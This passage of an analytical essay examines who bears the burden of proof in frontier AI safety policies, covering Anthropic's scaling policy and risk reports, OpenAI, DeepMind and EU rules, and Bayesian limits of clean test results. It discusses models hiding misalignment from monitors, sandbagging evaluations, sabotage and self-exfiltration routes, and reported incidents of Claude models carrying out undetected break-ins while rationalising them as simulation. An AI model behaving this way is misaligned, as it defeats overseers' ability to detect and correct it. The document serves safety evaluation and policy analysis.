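| "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" | Resistance to a whole class of attackers | A realistic attacker who repeatedly succeeds |

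The second claim could be true even if Claude Opus 4 was harmless. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed the protections, so people misread the decision when they cite it as proof that the model could help build a weapon. The third claim is stronger than it looks because, although Anthropic could not rule out one level of danger, it had to rule out the next with the same sort of evidence.

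Anthropic could be cautious partly because the protections were narrow. They centred on classifiers that block a small range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the protections to require a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests. They weren't meant to stop people from extracting single, widely available facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. The decision was also reversible, since Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

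### How the burden of proof moved in 2026

By early 2026, ruling out high risk had become much harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this state a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to find out which it was, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

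The same thing happened with AI research. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out the ability to automate its researchers' work by showing that a model failed an easier test, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Such a test is useful only while models fail it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

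Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions had included a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the burden of proof falls in different places:

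- The recommendations for the industry put it on developers. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its systems will not cause or enable a specified kind of catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone.
- The threshold for automated AI research puts it on whoever thinks the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic will treat it as met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress.
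- The promise to delay is conditional. If Anthropic has a model at that level and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or loses its lead.

The third provision looks like the second rule, but it takes effect only after Anthropic has positive evidence about its competitors. If Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is, the provision doesn't require it to wait. A similar promise to match competitors with strong safety measures requires "strong evidence" about all of them. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision with the company.

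The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the burden of proof. In Version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that constant or slowing overall progress would not count as crossing the research threshold, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But if other factors slowed the field down, a model could then have a very large effect on research without crossing the threshold.

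The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic training, as before. A model reaches the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it, instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, to develop a novel and potentially catastrophic weapon. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. This is a claim of absence, so one convincing demonstration of the ability would refute it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

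An error here would probably affect Anthropic's own safeguards less than one might expect, because for a model above the higher threshold, the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to steal the model or reliably bypass its safeguards.

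### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also slowing the release of a model, called Astra, because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. By December, OpenAI had given that rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI reported that the models' successes on its hardest test network supported the rating. The rating therefore rested on demonstrated ability rather than on OpenAI's inability to rule it out, which had slowed the release in August.

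Google DeepMind tries to act before there is a dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them. A model that reaches an alert threshold may not have the dangerous capability, but it could acquire it before the next round of tests, so the alert prompts a closer assessment and a response plan. Like the easy proxy tasks in an inability argument, these alerts deliberately allow false alarms to reduce the chance of missing a danger, and they stop being informative once every new model triggers them.

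The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) puts the burden on the developer more directly. Developers who sign this voluntary code agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public) are acceptable. They have to set measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that evaluators failed to bring out all of a model's abilities. A developer can meet the standard without proving that a capability is absent, but weaker tests call for a wider margin. Developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could apply the code conscientiously and reach different decisions about similar models.

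### The August 2026 Risk Report

Since Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it has had to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The report published on 14 August 2026 covers models up to 15 July, including an internal one called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released.

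Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, it was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test result that is equally likely from a stronger or a weaker model provides no evidence of which one produced it.

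The argument about misalignment is a chain of claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through one at a time. The most important ones are:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably can't plan or carry out harmful actions while keeping them hidden from Anthropic's checks.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
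- The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
- The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, are enough to consider.

All four are claims of absence or completeness, and none follows from a clean record alone. The first is the main support for the second. Years of seeing nothing seriously wrong are good evidence if a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment, but not if it could hide it. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

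A small calculation shows how much rests on it. Suppose Anthropic's monitoring would catch 99% of badly misaligned models that can't hide, but only 10% of those that can. If every model were in the first group, a clean record would favour "not misaligned" by 100 to 1, assuming no false alarms. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can hide. The probability of missing a misaligned model becomes

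0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.10

so the clean record favours "not misaligned" by only about 10 to 1. Better monitoring of models that can't hide would hardly change this figure.

Anthropic supports the first claim with tests in which its models do poorly at reasoning without writing down their thoughts, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and perform badly on purpose. Failing to find an ability does not prove that it is absent, and here the ability being tested for could itself help a model hide it. He also rejects the claim about the eight routes. Preparing for eight dangers it has thought of gives a developer little evidence about any others.

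Recent events give a separate reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a problem. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of US Representative Casar, the first of the break-ins that Claude models carried out during misconfigured cybersecurity tests took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

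These incidents show that Anthropic does not reliably notice dangerous behaviour even when it leaves a plain record, which lowers the 99% in the calculation. They don't show that the model has covert capabilities, because its reasoning was visible in the transcript.

Claims about safeguards can fail in the same way. Anthropic had released models with classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025, but the August report disclosed that the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and led Anthropic to lower its February verdict on its safeguards. The gap doesn't mean that a contractor misused a model. But a policy of adding safeguards whenever a danger can't be ruled out works only if the safeguards run everywhere the danger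 exists, which is another universal claim.

These reports rely heavily on prior beliefs. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) opens its case against sabotage with prior expectations based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models. These expectations are legitimate evidence, but they enter the decision formula as prior odds, which become less reliable with each new model that differs from its predecessors.

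### Is precaution unfalsifiable, or too expensive?

Critics of the second rule can object that "we cannot rule it out" is true of almost anything. If a company may add safeguards without showing that a capability exists, no result could prove the decision wrong, and outsiders learn nothing from the decision. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but it wrote that its internal uncertainty made for a weak public case.

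The objection goes too far for the 2025 decision. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Claude Opus 4 but left Sonnet 4 under ordinary protections, because its improvements on the relevant tests were more modest. Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need the level above ASL-3. When a rule leads to different decisions for different models, each decision can be checked against the evidence for that model. The objection is stronger for 2026, when models passed nearly all the quick tests. If every new model triggers a rule, triggering it gives no information about a particular model, although it may still be the right rule. If L is large enough, the best decision is to apply the stronger protections to every model until better evidence arrives, just as a hospital may isolate every patient with certain symptoms while it waits for test results.

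A policy can reduce the problem by stating in advance what would count as ruling out a capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy outlined a four-part standard, but phrases such as "strong evidence" and "a compelling case" left the final judgement to the company's chief executive and one other official. The standard in Version 3.4 is "a strong argument", which is more flexible and harder to check. Anthropic argues that fixed tests and lists of controls go out of date too quickly, and the fact that its models outgrew earlier tests supports this. Anthropic also accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and recommends that outside bodies decide which arguments are adequate.

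The more serious objection is that precaution could become too burdensome. Anthropic found ASL-3 manageable, but the next levels might require security that no company can achieve alone. It cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". A developer that stopped whenever it couldn't rule out a danger might then stop indefinitely, while less careful competitors carried on.

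The decision formula can account for part of this objection. If the only alternative to release is a long pause with little benefit to anyone, delay does more harm, L falls, and weaker evidence is enough. However, a developer loses revenue and market position when it delays, while the harm from a missed danger falls mostly on other people. The developer will therefore tend to choose a lower L than the public would, even if it estimates every probability honestly, which is a good reason for somebody else to set L. Mowshowitz has a related concern about companies changing thresholds when a model is about to cross them. He would let a company loosen its rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar than companies now apply, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why the rules shouldn't apply to it.

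### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can apply the decision formula only if evaluators publish its inputs, which they rarely do. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one measure reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine described how strongly results on similar prompts were correlated.

Kaur proposes a template that developers would complete for each category of harm before using a clean result in a safety case. It asks for:

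- the threat, the procedure and what counts as one trial
- the number of trials and failures, how many answers evaluators drew per prompt, and how strongly related prompts pass or fail together
- the upper bound on the harm rate, with and without an adjustment for that correlation
- how often the procedure succeeds on models known to be dangerous and on models known to be safe
- the evidence threshold, with the value of L and the prior odds behind it
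- how closely the test prompts resemble real use, and how well the results hold up under rewording and new kinds of attack

The last entry covers whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible number of clean results to provide the required evidence. If it is, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on, instead of running a larger benchmark.

These entries help readers distinguish results that would otherwise look alike, such as 520 harmless answers and three failed expert campaigns. With L = 100 and even odds, the campaigns may be enough to justify a release, while the 520 answers are far from enough if the harm rate in question is 0.1%. But a developer can't tell how strong the evidence from its campaigns is unless it knows how often its procedure succeeds on dangerous models and on safe ones.

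The entries for L and the prior odds would probably meet the most resistance, because a company would have to state publicly how bad it thinks a mistake would be and how likely it thought danger was at the outset. Kaur also wants developers to register their categories, sampling methods and decision criteria before they see the results, so that they can't pick a convenient threshold afterwards. Anthropic promises to publish its evaluations, their results and its reasoning, and to disclose where it has removed text from the public version, but its policy does not commit it to publishing figures as specific as those Kaur asks for.

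### What outside reviewers can check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic showed METR all the text it removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. A reviewer with this access can check whether the removed passages support the published conclusions, something other readers have to take on trust.

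METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities, and recommended more tests and better tracking of incidents. Both points proved relevant a year later. The August 2026 report relied heavily on the claim that models can't hide such reasoning, and Anthropic had failed to notice incidents in its own transcripts.

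Reviewers can also find gaps in an argument, ask whether the tests were large and varied enough, and say publicly where they disagree. Kaur thinks this check on the design of evaluations is the most distinctive contribution independent bodies can make. But reviewers can't prove an absence that the developer couldn't prove. A reviewer who works from a company's report also can't find an incident the company missed, unless she can search the underlying logs herself.

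Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to obtain an external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up, can request a review at other times. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

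When a full review takes place, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must not depend entirely on work from companies like it. Anthropic chooses them with the trust's approval and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Each part of the report must go to at least one reviewer, but different reviewers may see different parts. That could be a problem if most of an argument's claims depend on the first, because a reviewer who sees only the later claims can't judge whether the first one holds. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

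An outside reviewer could help most by measuring how often the company's checks work. She could run a model trained to misbehave inside Anthropic's systems, without telling the monitoring team, and count how often the team caught it. Anthropic already plans adversarial tests of its own auditing methods. If an outsider ran such tests and published the results, readers could replace the assumed 99% in the calculation above with a measured figure, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers know how to produce.
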